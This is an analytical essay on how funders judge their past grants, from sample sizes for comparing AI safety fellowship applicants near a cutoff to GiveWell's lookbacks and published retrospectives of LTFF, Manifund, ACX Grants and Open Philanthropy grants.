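The audit gives cohort sizes of 60 for MATS, 30 for ARENA and 12 to 16 for LASR Labs, and not everyone in a cohort was near the cutoff. A study with 60 people in each group would have only about a 20% chance of detecting the 10-point rise. Its margin of error would be about 18 points, so a disappointing result would not show that the programme had failed.

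Programmes would therefore have to pool their data. Weronika Żurek, who reviewed the field's talent shortages, estimates that 2,000 to 2,500 people will graduate from AI safety research fellowships in 2026. If a fifth of them were near a cutoff, one year would provide 400 to 500 narrow winners, enough for the simplest comparison.

People turned down by one programme can often apply to others, which raises the number of people the study needs. If 30% of the near misses join an equally good programme, the 10-point difference shrinks to 7 and the study needs about 790 people per group. Pooled records would at least show how often this happens.

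Adjusting for scores, through the curve f in the regression, also increases the required sample. When scores are spread evenly around the cutoff, even a straight-line adjustment quadruples it, to about 1,540 per group. An evaluator can avoid this by comparing a narrow band of applicants without adjusting for scores, but only if scores within that band barely predict applicants' results. In Howell's energy data, rank did not predict firms' results. Programmes can check whether the same is true of their own scores.

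### The marginal grant and the best one

Regression discontinuity measures the effect of a grant on applicants near the cutoff. This is what a funder needs to know when deciding whether to fund 70 applicants instead of 60. But a speculative portfolio gets most of its value from a few big successes, and the effect on borderline applicants may be a poor guide to those.

The ML4Good commenter made this point about training programmes, arguing that they exist mainly for their best three participants, who were expected to achieve more than the other 12 combined. The commenter added that the proposed study would never compare those three with anyone similar. Thomas-Walters replied that the strongest applicants are also the most likely to succeed without help, so a programme may make more difference to the borderline ones.

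The people whose careers a programme changes most may not account for most of its value. Suppose a programme raises a star's contribution from 100 units to 105, and turns someone who would have contributed nothing into a researcher who contributes 2. The second person owes their whole career in the field to the programme, but the star's improvement is worth more. Marius Hobbhahn says that Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, wouldn't exist without MATS. If that is true, one such case could outweigh a whole cohort of borderline participants, and comparing applicants just above and below the cutoff would miss it.

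How much this limits the method depends on whether selectors can recognise future top performers. The ML4Good commenter didn't think that anyone admitted from the lowest-rated tenth had ever finished in the top tenth. This is weak evidence, because a cohort of 15 includes only one or two people from the lowest-rated tenth. Even if ratings had no predictive value, there would be about a 12% chance that none of 20 such people finished in the top tenth.

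Some funders have no borderline applicants to study. When Coefficient Giving gave $160 million to a new alignment organisation, no similar organisation had narrowly missed the same grant. The method suits funders that make many small grants of the same kind, such as fellowships and the LTFF's grants to individuals.

Even those funders would struggle to measure whether their grants produce hits. If selectors can recognise the likely hits, those applicants will be far above the cutoff, where the method can't measure the grant's effect. Otherwise, some hits will be near the cutoff, but too few to measure the effect there. To detect that grants doubled the chance of a hit from 1% to 2%, a study would need about 2,300 people in each group, but the LTFF made only a little over 820 grants in its entire history.

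## What foundations outside AI safety found when they reviewed their own grants

A funder with no near misses to study can still compare a grant's results with what it expected. GiveWell does this in unusual numerical detail, in reviews called lookbacks. Most of its grants pay for things like vaccinations and bed nets, which are far easier to check than research, so any trouble it has with lookbacks is likely to be worse for speculative grants.

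As GiveWell's *What We’ve Learned from Our First Lookbacks* explains, it usually reviews a grant two to three years after making it. The procedure has four steps:

1. Go back to the model behind the original decision, with its assumptions about costs, people reached and benefits.
2. Collect new data from the grantee's records, more recent research, and conversations with the grantee and others.
3. Build a new cost-effectiveness model with this information.
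4. Compare the two estimates, look for the cause of any difference, and ask whether the grant would be worth making again.

The table covers six grants or sets of grants that GiveWell has reviewed since 2025. It often states cost-effectiveness as a multiple of the good done by giving people cash.

| Grantee and programme | Expected | Later estimate | Main reason for the change |
|---|---|---|---|
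| New Incentives: payments for vaccinating children, Nigeria | 4,300 deaths averted | 7,900 | Half the cost per child |
| Helen Keller Intl: vitamin A, Nigeria | 2,200 deaths averted | 450 | Less deficiency, and more children covered anyway |
| Evidence Action: chlorine dispensers, East Africa and Malawi | 5 million users | 2 million | Faulty monitoring data |
| Against Malaria Foundation: bed nets, Democratic Republic of the Congo | Original estimate | About the same | None |
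| Results for Development: pneumonia treatment, Tanzania | 5 times cash | 9 times cash | More clinics with the medicine in stock |
| Fortify Health: fortified flour, India | Original estimate | About twice as cost-effective | Half the cost per person |

GiveWell didn't choose these grants at random. It picked the first two partly because they were large or important and could inform upcoming decisions, so the table doesn't show how accurate GiveWell's estimates are on average. It does show that an experienced funder working with measurable programmes can be wrong by a factor of two to five.

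### Two surprises in opposite directions

New Incentives makes small payments to carers in northern Nigeria who bring children for routine vaccinations. GiveWell expected its first $17 million to cost about $40 per child enrolled, but the cost was about $20. GiveWell attributes the saving to larger scale, greater efficiency and the devaluation of the Nigerian currency, though it hadn't worked out how much each contributed. A funder can learn to expect lower costs at scale, but the devaluation was mostly luck. The devaluation may also have given carers less reason to come, because the payments were worth only 77% as much in real terms as in the original trial, according to GiveWell's *Lookback* (2025) on New Incentives.

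The figure of 7,900 deaths averted is the product of a series of estimates, not a direct count. A reader can roughly rebuild it from numbers that GiveWell and others have discussed publicly.

| Step | Rough value | Where the value comes from |
|---|---|---|
| Children enrolled, at $20 each | 850,000 | Spending and enrolment records |
| Share who would otherwise have gone unvaccinated | 19% | An earlier trial, adjusted for one state |
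| Chance that an unvaccinated child dies of a disease the vaccines target | 5.5% | Modelled disease data (middle of a 3–8% range) |
| Reduction in that risk from vaccination | 50% | Earlier studies, adjusted |
| Extra deaths averted from other causes | 0.75 for each of the above | A very uncertain assumption |

The product is 850,000 × 0.19 × 0.055 × 0.5 × 1.75 ≈ 7,800. The lookback had good new data only for the first step, so it mainly tested the cost per child and carried most of the other inputs forward. GiveWell was still waiting for surveys comparing vaccination rates before and after New Incentives arrived, and it described its adjustment for weaker vaccine effects in Nigeria as very speculative.

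Helen Keller Intl supports government campaigns that give vitamin A capsules to young children. GiveWell had expected it to deliver about 11 million capsules to 2.75 million children in two years. It delivered about 11 million capsules to 2.5 million children. Anyone who judged the grant by capsule count would have called it a success.

The estimate of deaths averted fell by about 80% for two reasons. First, GiveWell had thought that 25% of Nigerian children were deficient in vitamin A, and now thinks that 14% are. Together with lower estimates for measles and diarrhoea, this reduced cost-effectiveness by about 60%. Second, GiveWell had assumed that only 5% of children would get the capsules without Helen Keller's help, and now thinks that about 45% would. The share of capsules that made a difference therefore falls from 95% to 55%, a reduction of 42%. Applying both reductions to the original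 estimate of 2,200 deaths averted gives 2,200 × 0.40 × 0.58 ≈ 510, close to the new estimate of 450.

Some of these errors reflect worse on the original decision than others. The deficiency figure came from a widely used database, and the survey that later replaced it wasn't available when GiveWell approved the grant in April 2021. The 5% was a rough guess that GiveWell used for every country where it supported Helen Keller. GiveWell acknowledges that it missed a chance to survey at least three of the five Nigerian states before the campaigns began.

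The new estimate is uncertain too. The survey used two measures of deficiency that disagreed sharply, and GiveWell doesn't fully understand why. Using its current model, GiveWell rates the programme nationally as 9 times as cost-effective as cash transfers with the new survey and 16 times with the old database. A lookback can therefore replace one doubtful estimate with another, so a changed estimate doesn't always mean the funder has learned something about the grant.

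GiveWell's better data also caused problems during the grant. In 2022, GiveWell estimated cost-effectiveness separately for each state, and Helen Keller left two states soon after starting work there because their estimates were low. The state governments were unhappy, and Helen Keller reported that coverage fell. GiveWell now plans to be more cautious about leaving places whose estimates fall just below its threshold. It also plans to investigate whether choosing the states with the highest estimates exposes it to the optimizer's curse.

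### The first lookback needed correcting

GiveWell published its summary of the two lookbacks on 9 July 2025 and found an error in the New Incentives figures on 21 July. In the first version, GiveWell estimated that the roughly $120 million it had directed to New Incentives had averted or would avert 27,000 deaths, compared with 17,000 under the original assumptions. GiveWell had miscalculated the cost per death averted, and the 27,000 should have been about 45,000.

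It also decided the comparison was misleading, because it included money New Incentives hadn't yet spent and children it hadn't yet enrolled. The corrected version covers only the first $17 million. In both versions, the programme had done much better than expected.

The figure of 17,000 was also weak because GiveWell calculated it by putting the old cost per child into its current model. The difference between 17,000 and 27,000 therefore reflected only the change in cost, and a mistake elsewhere in the model would have affected both numbers and gone unnoticed. A funder that wants to test its original judgement should save a copy of the original model and compare its output with the current model's.

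A reader had meanwhile spent 90 minutes checking the first version and concluded, in *Sanity check*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, that 27,000 was about twice the plausible figure. The reader started with the 1.5 million children that GiveWell mentioned and assumed that 19% of them wouldn't otherwise have been vaccinated. Vaccines could save at most 5% of those, the reader estimated, which gives about 14,000 deaths averted. A GiveWell researcher replied that 1.5 million was the enrolment for a single year, and that the full $120 million would cover about 6.3 million children. With that number, the reader's method gives a ceiling of about 60,000, well above the corrected 45,000.

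GiveWell didn't say in its correction whether this exchange helped it find the error, which was in the opposite direction from what the reader suspected. But the reader could make the check, and GiveWell could show where it went wrong, only because the intermediate numbers were public or easy to supply.

### Five million users or two

GiveWell's grant of about $65 million for chlorine dispensers in Kenya, Uganda and Malawi shows how a lookback can miss a large problem. Evidence Action installs the dispensers beside wells and other water points, and people turn a valve to add chlorine to their water. GiveWell's September 2025 *Lookback* on the dispensers reported that Evidence Action was running about 53,000 of them, slightly more than planned. Evidence Action's routine monitoring found chlorine in 56% of households' water, compared with the 55% GiveWell had projected.

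A separate study in Kenya had already given reason to doubt the monitoring, because it found much less chlorine use in some of the same villages. Evidence Action then ran two surveys side by side in 69 Kenyan villages. Its own staff repeated the routine monitoring, while independent interviewers tried to visit every household. The independent results implied about 40% fewer users. GiveWell had no comparable data from Uganda and Malawi, so it assumed a 25% reduction there. Overall, it lowered its estimate of the grant's cost-effectiveness from 7 times that of cash transfers to 5 times.

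That reduction was far too small. By February 2026, independent surveys in Uganda and Malawi had put the number of users at roughly 2 million instead of 5 million, according to GiveWell's *Podcast Episode 25*. GiveWell thinks five or six separate problems contributed. For example, Evidence Action's staff measured chlorine by matching a water sample to a colour wheel, a subjective method that depends on the light. Staff also departed from the written rules, perhaps in choosing which households to visit. Small biases like these multiply, so four that each inflate the count by 25% would together inflate it by a factor of 1.25⁴ ≈ 2.4, nearly enough to turn 2 million into 5 million.

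GiveWell decided not to renew its funding in Kenya, and later in Uganda and Malawi. It still says the 2022 grant was the right decision given what it knew then, but that it should have paid for independent checks earlier. All of its recent safe water grants include outside surveys. Evidence Action cut back the programme and published an account, *Following the Evidence Even When It's Hard*. In the parts of Uganda where it is keeping dispensers, it expects about 470,000 of the 1.8 million people within reach to use them.

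### Looking for an effect on deaths

GiveWell tried to check the last step of its model for bed nets in the Democratic Republic of the Congo, which is the nets' effect on children's deaths. Provinces distribute nets at different times, so children born shortly after a campaign have better protection than those born shortly before one. GiveWell's researchers compared these groups using a national household survey in which mothers report their children's births and deaths (GiveWell, *Podcast Episode 29*).

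In April and June 2026, GiveWell said that mosquito-net campaigns had reduced the risk of child death by about a quarter. The analysis it described in August gave a smaller and less certain estimate. GiveWell's *Footnotes for "Our Largest Grant To Date"* reports that mortality was 16% (1.3 percentage points) lower among children born in the year after a campaign, with a 95% interval from a fall of 2.8 points to a rise of 0.3. A joint test of all the groups born after a campaign gives stronger evidence of an effect (p = 0.021).

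The 16% fits GiveWell's model quite well. The model predicts a 28% fall in malaria deaths in the first year, and malaria may cause up to half of all child deaths in the areas studied, so total child deaths should fall by up to 14%. But the interval is wide enough to fit a much smaller effect too. GiveWell has hired an independent researcher to repeat the analysis and intends to submit it for peer review.

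This is the closest any of these lookbacks comes to directly measuring lives saved. But it estimates the effect of net campaigns in general, including those that other funders paid for, and GiveWell still needs a model to work out how many deaths its own grant averted.

The findings informed a $276 million grant, the largest GiveWell has ever made. Coefficient Giving provided most of the money. GiveWell's *The Research behind Our $276 Million Grant for Malaria Nets in DRC* explains how the research changed the programme as well as its size. Over 80% of children under one slept under a net just after a campaign, but only about 50% did two years later and 20% after three. GiveWell is therefore paying for campaigns every 24 months instead of every 30 in up to five provinces with high malaria mortality.

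GiveWell hadn't done this analysis earlier, although the data and method already existed. In *Looking Back to Give Better* (2026), the transcript of a webinar held that June, staff explain that the research team had been too small, and that AI tools have since made the coding and the processing of interviews much quicker.

### Grants that work through governments

GiveWell's technical assistance grants are the most like speculative grants. They pay for experts who help governments run health programmes, so their success depends on persuading officials and adapting when plans change. GiveWell (2026) reviewed five technical assistance programmes, which had received about $45 million. It concluded that they had broadly met their goals and that it would fund them again, but it was highly uncertain about this.

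The Tanzanian pneumonia programme had the best evidence of the five. The share of government clinics with a child-friendly form of the antibiotic amoxicillin in stock rose from 48% in 2017 to 90% in 2022. But the government already wanted to increase supply, so some of the increase would have happened without GiveWell's $13 million. To estimate how much, the grantee, Results for Development, also tracked medicines that the grants didn't target.

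The answer depends heavily on which medicine one uses for comparison. GiveWell's *Lookback* (2025) on the Tanzanian grants gives stock levels for four such medicines from May 2020 to March 2022.

| Medicine | May 2020 | March 2022 | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Amoxicillin (funded)** | 80% | 90% | +10 |
| Zinc and rehydration salts | 69% | 59% | −10 |
| Benzylpenicillin | 84% | 90% | +6 |
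| Iron and folic acid | 76% | 90% | +14 |
| Paracetamol | 62% | 99% | +37 |

Amoxicillin gained 20 points relative to zinc and rehydration salts but lost 27 relative to paracetamol. In the webinar, a GiveWell researcher listed paracetamol among the medicines whose supply grew more slowly than amoxicillin's, which doesn't match these figures. Amoxicillin's biggest gains came before 2020, when the survey tracked only a few other medicines, and its low starting level left plenty of room to rise. GiveWell acknowledges that it should have chosen a comparison medicine in advance. It estimates that the grants were 9 times as cost-effective as cash, with a middle 50% range of 2 to 13.

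The other programmes had similar problems. In India, Evidence Action's data showed a 34-point rise in the share of schoolchildren taking iron supplements, while government data showed a 17-point rise. Officials praised the grantees, but sometimes while the grantees were present. GiveWell had also been vague about what it expected. For instance, it said that Evidence Action would help train health workers in Liberia to use a new test, but not how many or by when.

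Some of the benefits were unplanned. A Tanzanian official said that Results for Development had also helped the government forecast its need for HIV drugs and bed nets. A review limited to the original milestones would have left this out, and GiveWell doesn't intend to judge such grants mainly by the share of milestones met. For future grants of this kind, it plans to spend less time on detailed models and more on a grantee's track record and relationships with officials. It also separates shocks it could have foreseen, such as a Kenyan presidential election that delayed a vaccine, from those it couldn't, such as COVID-19.

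GiveWell would make all five of these grants again, whereas better data led it to withdraw from the dispensers. The difference in evidence may explain this, since reviewers tend to reach the funder's original conclusion when the evidence is too weak to contradict it. GiveWell also spent only one to two weeks on each programme and kept many of the original assumptions, which makes a reversal even less likely.

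### Reviews of large foundation programmes

Older foundations have reviewed whole programmes more often than they have re-estimated single grants. From 1996, the Hewlett Foundation spent $20 million over ten years trying to reduce poverty and develop local leaders in three low-income areas of California. The areas were West Oakland, East Palo Alto and the Mayfair area of San Jose (EPA Today, *Making Community Improvements*, 2007). Hewlett then commissioned two outside researchers, Prudence Brown and Leila Fiester, to find out what had gone wrong, and published their report as *Hard Lessons*.

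The Hewlett Foundation calls the programme "an acknowledged disappointment". Life in the three neighbourhoods improved, but not by enough to justify the money and effort. The report also concluded that this kind of work doesn't suit every foundation. A written review like this can explain how a programme went wrong, which a spreadsheet can't, but "disappointment" is hard to compare across programmes because readers can't tell from it whether Hewlett got half of what it expected or a tenth.

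The James Irvine Foundation committed $60 million to CORAL, an after-school programme for children from low-performing schools in five Californian cities. It reviewed the programme while there was still money left to redirect, and about halfway through it made regular reading lessons a central part of the sessions. Irvine published an account of the problems. Irvine and Hewlett explained why they had gone public in *Let's Stop Reinventing Potholes*, an article in The Chronicle of Philanthropy.

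The Gates Foundation paid for a much larger outside evaluation. Starting in 2009, three American school districts and four charter school networks spent about $575 million, some $212 million of it from the foundation, on a programme to improve teaching. They rated teachers using classroom observations and pupils' test results, then used the ratings in decisions about training, pay and dismissal. Researchers at RAND and the American Institutes for Research compared the pupils' results with those of similar schools outside the programme. The participating schools introduced the ratings, but their pupils did no better overall.

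RAND published its final report in June 2018, eight months after Bill Gates announced that the foundation would stop funding new projects based on teacher ratings. The full results came too late to prompt that decision, although earlier findings may have contributed. The comparison with other schools makes this the most convincing of the three reviews, but the review took most of a decade and needed an outcome that schools were already measuring.

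### Why failures go unreported

GiveWell's chief executive, Elie Hassenfeld, said in the webinar that, as far as he knew, it was "extremely rare" for a funder to compare actual with expected results systematically and apply the lessons. He was promoting GiveWell's work at the time, but his claim is consistent with a 2016 survey by the Center for Effective Philanthropy and the Center for Evaluation Innovation, in which most foundations said they found it hard to get useful lessons from their evaluations. When foundations do publish a failure, it attracts notice. *Foundations Embrace Failure* (Cohen 2011) still discussed Hewlett's report four years after it came out.

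Foundations have little to gain from publishing a failure. Most don't depend on public donations, so they lose no funding by staying silent. A failure report can embarrass the staff who chose the programme and harm grantees who need other funders. Hewlett and Irvine argued that silence also does harm, because other foundations then repeat the same mistakes. But the foundation that publishes bears most of the embarrassment even though much of the benefit goes to others.

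Grantees also have some influence over what readers learn. Staff at New Incentives and Helen Keller read GiveWell's lookbacks before publication, which can catch factual errors but may also encourage gentler wording. Evidence Action was unusually helpful in taking part in the checks that eventually led it to lose much of its funding. If funders punish grantees much more for bad results than for having no results, fewer will agree to be checked.

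A list of mistakes can't replace a full record of results. GiveWell keeps a public page of its mistakes, where it tries to include those that were preventable and led to meaningful changes. That rule is sensible for such a page, but if a funder of speculative grants published only its preventable errors and its successes, readers would not see the reasonable grants that achieved nothing, which should be most of the portfolio.

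### What research funders can copy

A lookback needs a record of what the funder expected, such as forecasts and written reasons for each grant. The dispensers grant shows that funders of speculative research should also pay someone independent to check a few of a grantee's most important claims.

GiveWell underestimated how many Nigerian children would get vitamin A without its funding, which may be the most useful finding for a research funder. The mistake led GiveWell to check its other grants for the same error. An AI safety funder could check for it too, by counting how many of the projects it rejected went ahead anyway.

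AI safety funders would find the final steps of the calculation much harder to copy. GiveWell can multiply the number of extra vaccinated children by a risk of death because other researchers have studied vaccines and child mortality for decades. AI safety funders have no such evidence. A lookback on one of their research grants could establish that the researchers did the work and that a company used it. That would be like confirming that Helen Keller delivered its capsules, which does not show how many deaths the capsules prevented.

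Lookbacks are most valuable when a funder expects to support the same programme again. GiveWell used what it learned about nets from one grant to help design another worth $276 million. A research project seldom needs funding again in the same form once it has answered its question or failed to. Fellowships and training courses are exceptions, because they run every year at a known cost per person.

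Reviewing a handful of grants works less well when most of the value comes from a few hits. If only one grant in a portfolio of 100 is a hit, a funder that reviews ten at random has a 90% chance of missing it. A research funder would do better to check every grant briefly, then study the apparent hits in depth, along with a random sample of the rest to see what the brief checks missed.

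## Retrospectives of AI safety grants

AI safety funders appear to have published nothing as detailed as GiveWell's lookbacks. The public reviews of their grants mostly cover small programmes, and many rely on examples the funder picked or on grantees' accounts of their own progress.

### An outsider reviews the LTFF

In June 2021, Sempere's *2018-2019 Long-Term Future Fund Grantees* examined the outcomes of grants from the LTFF's November 2018 and April 2019 rounds. By then, grantees had had at least two years to produce something. Sempere left out five grants, worth $195,000, because of a perceived conflict of interest. For each of the other 23, Sempere searched Google, LessWrong and the Effective Altruism Forum, mostly without contacting the grantee, and chose one of five verdicts.

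| Verdict | Money | Grants |
|---|---|---|
| More successful than expected | $178,500 (22%) | 6 (26%) |
| As successful as expected | $147,250 (18%) | 5 (22%) |
| Less successful than hoped | $80,000 (10%) | 3 (13%) |
| Unsuccessful | $110,000 (14%) | 3 (13%) |
| Very little information | $287,900 (36%) | 6 (26%) |
| **Total** | **$803,650** | **23** |

Readers can get very different success rates from these verdicts.

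| Definition of success | Share of grants | Share of money |
|---|---|---|
| Beat expectations, out of all 23 | 26% | 22% |
| Met or beat expectations, out of all 23 | 48% | 41% |
| Met or beat expectations, out of the 17 with enough information | 65% | 63% |

Sempere summarized the results as "a 30 to 40% success rate", without saying how to calculate it. Six of the 17 (35%) beat expectations, which falls in that range. Sempere found the rate disappointing, but thought it might mean that the fund was taking the right amount of risk. One reader thought instead that results this positive meant the fund wasn't taking enough risk.

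The 48% rate includes the six grants with very little information as failures, and the 65% rate excludes them. Sempere at first suspected that these projects had failed, but then followed up on some of them and found work that was unpublished or hard to find. If all six had met expectations, the rate would be 17 out of 23, or 74%. Including the five grants that Sempere left out widens the possible range to between 39% and 79%. The six grants also make up a larger share of the money than of the 23 grants, because they averaged about $48,000 each and the other 17 about $30,000.

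A bigger problem is that the meaning of "expected" is unclear. The LTFF hadn't published numerical forecasts for these grants, so Sempere had to infer its expectations from its write-ups. Sempere told a reader that the test was whether a grant had achieved the purpose in the fund's rationale, or something similarly valuable if the plan had changed. This test mostly checks whether grantees did what they said they would do.

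Whether a speculative grant counts as "as successful as expected" depends heavily on what "expected" means. Suppose a grant has a 10% chance of being worth 100 units and is otherwise worthless, so its expected value is 10. If "as expected" means 10 units, 90% of such grants will fall short even when the fund's estimates are perfect. If it means the most likely outcome, the 90% that achieve nothing will count as "as successful as expected".

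The verdicts also have no category for exceptional success. A reader pointed out that one grant could have produced 99% of the portfolio's value and the table would not show it, and Sempere agreed that more categories would have been better. One of the two evaluations Sempere published covers the grant to Robert Miles, who makes YouTube videos about AI safety. Miles's videos had averaged about 20,000 views when the LTFF gave him $39,000, and the nine he made over the next two years averaged 107,000. If the fund paid $39,000 for each of those two years, the cost was about 8 cents a view. Sempere rated the grant more successful than expected, but acknowledged that its value probably depends on whether the videos produce researchers, donors or broader change in society, which nobody had measured.

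Sempere kept the other verdicts private, showing them only to some of the fund's managers, a few of whom found them at least somewhat useful. Sempere argued that most grantees had probably taken a reasonable risk and that a public verdict of failure could hurt them, especially if it was wrong. This is a good reason not to name individuals who failed. But keeping the verdicts private prevents outsiders from checking them, and changing one verdict moves the success rate by four to six percentage points. A second reviewer could have judged the same 23 grants in confidence, and the two reviewers could have published how often they agreed.

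### Manifund's favourites and poor fits

Manifund has been more willing to name grants it has doubts about. *What makes a good "regrant"?* (Richardson, 2025) discusses three regrants that Manifund especially liked and three that "maybe weren't a good fit". Richardson had recently joined Manifund's staff and described the judgements as low-confidence.

| Regrant | Amount | Verdict | Main reason |
|---|---|---|---|
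| Timaeus, studying how structure forms inside AI models during training | $143,200 | Favourite | First funding, so work began months earlier |
| ChinaTalk, a newsletter and podcast | $37,000 | Favourite | Early coverage of the Chinese AI company DeepSeek, in an area other funders avoided |
| A survey of AI safety research in 2024 | $9,000 | Favourite | Fast, small and followed by money from other donors |
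| Epoch AI, to pilot a new benchmark | $200,000 | Poor fit | Few public details, and a risk of speeding up AI development |
| AI Frontiers, a publication from CAIS | $250,000 | Poor fit | The regrantor runs CAIS |
| SaferAI, which works on AI risk management | $100,000 | Poor fit | Possibly growing too fast for its leaders' experience |

The three poor fits received $550,000, nearly three times as much as the favourites. Manifund's founder, Austin Chen, added that Manifund wasn't calling them bad grants. They were poor fits because Manifund wanted regrantors to act like early investors in overlooked people, and these organisations were already well known and mostly well funded. Richardson's review therefore focuses more on counterfactuals than on results. It was also too early to judge some of the results, since AI Frontiers had launched only two weeks before the review and SaferAI's grant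 dated from that February.

The regrantors had objections. Adam Gleave, who funded SaferAI, said that it couldn't take Open Philanthropy's money and so had few other sources. If so, the grant may have made more difference than Richardson thought. Dan Hendrycks, who runs CAIS, said that his earlier regrant for WMDP, a benchmark of hazardous knowledge, would have been a fairer example because it was similar and there had been more time to see its results. Neel Nanda was less enthusiastic than Richardson about one of the favourites, the survey of AI safety research, which Nanda had helped fund.

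### Whether a few successes can prove a programme's value

When Manifund raised money for its 2026 programme, it described its giving as hits-based and argued that "looking at a few successes can prove the value of our program", naming seven successful projects. Chen's team had also asked Claude, Anthropic's AI model, to search the regrants and rank the best in retrospect. The published list includes Claude's top five choices and its eighth.

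| Project | Regrants | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | $335,000 | Grew from eight people to about forty, and tested models for OpenAI and Anthropic |
| WMDP | $190,000 | Became a standard test in research on making models forget dangerous knowledge |
| Timaeus | $143,000 | Merged with Resolution, which received $160 million |
| ChinaTalk | $38,000 | Grew to five full-time staff |
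| Joseph Bloom | $25,000 | Released widely used research software and joined the UK AI Security Institute |
| Robert Long | $7,200 | Founded Eleos AI, which studies whether AI systems could have welfare |
| Neuronpedia | $2,500 | Built research tools that DeepMind and Anthropic use |

These projects received about $741,000. According to Manifund's *Where regrantors give*, 22 regrantors have given $5.1 million to 201 projects, so the list covers about 15% of the money and leaves out 194 projects. The page includes regrantors' reasons for their grants but no outcomes.

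A few hits can, in principle, justify a whole programme. Let H be the value of the hits, c the share of it that depended on the programme, R the net value of all the other grants, and C what the money would have achieved elsewhere. The programme was worth funding if

cH + R > C

Suppose the hits are worth $20 million, the other grants achieved nothing, and the programme's $5.1 million would have done $5.1 million of good elsewhere. The programme was then worthwhile if at least 26% of the hits' value depended on it. If the other grants did $2 million of net harm, the required share rises to 36%. A list of successes gives some idea of the hits' value, but no information about the net value of the other grants and usually little about how much of the hits' value depended on the programme.

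R could be negative. Richardson worried that Epoch AI's benchmark might help companies train more capable models. The regrant for that benchmark was more than a quarter as large as all the regrants on the list of successes combined. Manifund could learn more about R by reviewing a random sample of 20 of the other 194 projects. If none of the 20 were harmful, up to about 14% of the 194 could still be, but knowing that would be much better than having no information.

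The evidence on c is mixed. Long told Manifund that his grant was "absolutely clutch", and it funded five weeks of research, time he might otherwise have spent applying for jobs. Manifund acknowledges that Apollo, which accounts for 45% of the money on the list, had already received $2 million from Open Philanthropy and the Survival and Flourishing Fund. Richardson thought that Timaeus would probably have found funding anyway, though later. In its main argument that its hits have covered the programme's cost, Manifund values the Timaeus regrant as if it were an investment, so the argument depends heavily on one project.

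The list is even weaker evidence that Manifund's regrantors choose well. If each of 201 independent projects had only a 1% chance of being a hit, the chance of at least one hit would be 87%, and it would rise to 98% if each project had a 2% chance. Manifund named seven successes, but it chose them after seeing the results and hadn't defined success beforehand, so the number can't be compared with another funder's.

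Claude's ranking doesn't fix this, because an AI model that searches public sources will tend to favour projects that became well known, just as a person would. A short outcome report by the model on each of the 201 projects would be more useful, since the work of covering every grant is a main reason funders look at only a few.

### Grantees' own accounts

The writer Scott Alexander came closer to covering every grant. His program, ACX Grants, made awards in late 2021 and early 2024 at a total cost of about $3 million. Only a few of the grants were for AI safety. In 2025 he emailed past grantees, asked them to fill in a form, and published their answers with his comments in *ACX Grants 1-3 Year Updates* on his blog, Astral Codex Ten.

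Seventeen of the post's 73 numbered entries (23%) report no update or no response. Grantees became harder to reach with time, and updates are missing for 13 of the 40 entries from the older round, compared with 4 of the 33 from the newer one. Alexander searched for many of the missing projects online and used an AI model to summarise the progress of one, a gel for healing the brain after a stroke.

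Alexander gives no overall success rate, and some entries show why one would be hard to calculate. A campaign for a new voting system in Seattle failed, but it prompted the city council to put a rival reform on the ballot, which narrowly passed. Alexander wasn't sure whether to call the grant a success. Another team abandoned its software for checking drug trials and moved into AI safety, which he says ACX Grants "(almost) always approves of". If a funder counts any worthwhile change of direction as a success, very few grants to talented people will count as failures.

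Most of the evidence comes from the grantees, who have a reason to sound successful. One group told Alexander that its project had gone well but asked him to keep the details private. He was most impressed by the advocacy organisations, though he wondered whether lobbyists were simply better than scientists at describing their achievements. One of the grantees he admired most was Good Ancestors, which lobbies the Australian government on AI safety. He estimated that the grantees' work had moved the government's attention to catastrophic AI risk from a middling outcome to the 60th percentile, but nobody has measured this effect and it is unclear how anyone would.

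Alexander estimated that startups from the programme were worth about $50 million, but used this only as a rough sanity check on value for money. An early investor would typically own 5% of them, a stake worth $2.5 million. Startups were about a fifth of the grants, so if the charitable four fifths did equally well, they were "worth" another $10 million. This means 80% of the $12.5 million total depends on the assumption that charities did as well as startups. Much of the startup value came from an old $22 million valuation of one company, the prediction market Manifold.

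His most useful finding may be that when he had liked an idea but couldn't see how it would eventually have an impact, his doubt was almost always correct. If this is right, it supports checking the path to impact before making a grant, though he was recalling those doubts after learning the results.

### Check-ins and renewals as review

Larger funders do much of their reviewing in private, while grants are still running. Open Philanthropy originally expected to evaluate each grant in depth and publish the results. By 2018 it had changed its mind, as Davis (2018), in *An Update to How We're Thinking About Grant Check-Ins*, explains. Staff instead phoned grantees about every six months and recorded three kinds of information:

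- **Updates** raised or lowered the funder's expectations for the grant.
- **Lessons** changed how the staff member thought about giving.
- **Impact** meant a major milestone that had probably made the world better or worse.

When a grant came up for renewal, the investigator scored the original predictions and tried to answer the questions the first investigation had left open, without repeating all of it. Longview Philanthropy's *Grantmaking* describes similar check-ins, where staff ask how the grant has performed against their expectations and whether they would make it again. Longview also investigates each renewal from scratch, which takes more time but makes staff more likely to notice that an old assumption was wrong.

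Davis argues that tracking single grants closely teaches a hits-based funder little, because the failure of a grant with a 50% chance of working shouldn't necessarily change anyone's mind. The results of many grants together can teach it more. If a funder correctly estimated that each of 100 independent grants had a 50% chance of working, 35 or fewer would work only about 0.2% of the time. Seeing only 35 succeed would therefore show that the funder was too optimistic, even though no single failure would. So staff need to add up the results across grants, as Open Philanthropy did with its scored predictions.

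Renewal decisions also miss results that arrive late. Open Philanthropy funded a programme to help Haitian farmers get seasonal work in the United States. It helped 58 people in 2016, against a goal of 150, which was largely why Open Philanthropy didn't renew the grant. After the grant ended, two of the participating farms obtained another 59 visas for Haitian workers. Open Philanthropy noticed and published this result, but a funder that reviews only the grants it might renew would have missed it. The slow recognition of novel papers suggests that long-shot research grants are especially likely to produce results after the funding ends.

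A renewal isn't proof of success. Davis says that grantees in policy and field-building rarely succeeded or failed clearly during a grant, and lists several that Open Philanthropy renewed without major news. Funders may also renew because their budget has grown, or stop because their strategy has changed. The person who recommended the grant usually judges whether to continue it, so an early mistake may go uncorrected through several renewals.

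Open Philanthropy decided to publish mainly the clearest or largest lessons and successes. That saves time, but readers see an unrepresentative selection of grants. In one published case, it gave $3 million to groups campaigning against battery cages for hens. More than 200 American companies pledged to stop using eggs from caged hens, though Davis warns that much or all of this may have been inevitable after the early pledges, which came before the funding.

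### How the designs compare

| Review | Who judged | Against what expectation | Coverage | Counterfactual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sempere on the LTFF, 2021 | One outsider | The fund's written reasons, as Sempere read them | 23 of 28 grants, with enough information on 17 | Touched on in a published example |
| Richardson on Manifund, 2025 | A new employee | What a good regrant should look like | Six chosen regrants | Central to the verdicts |
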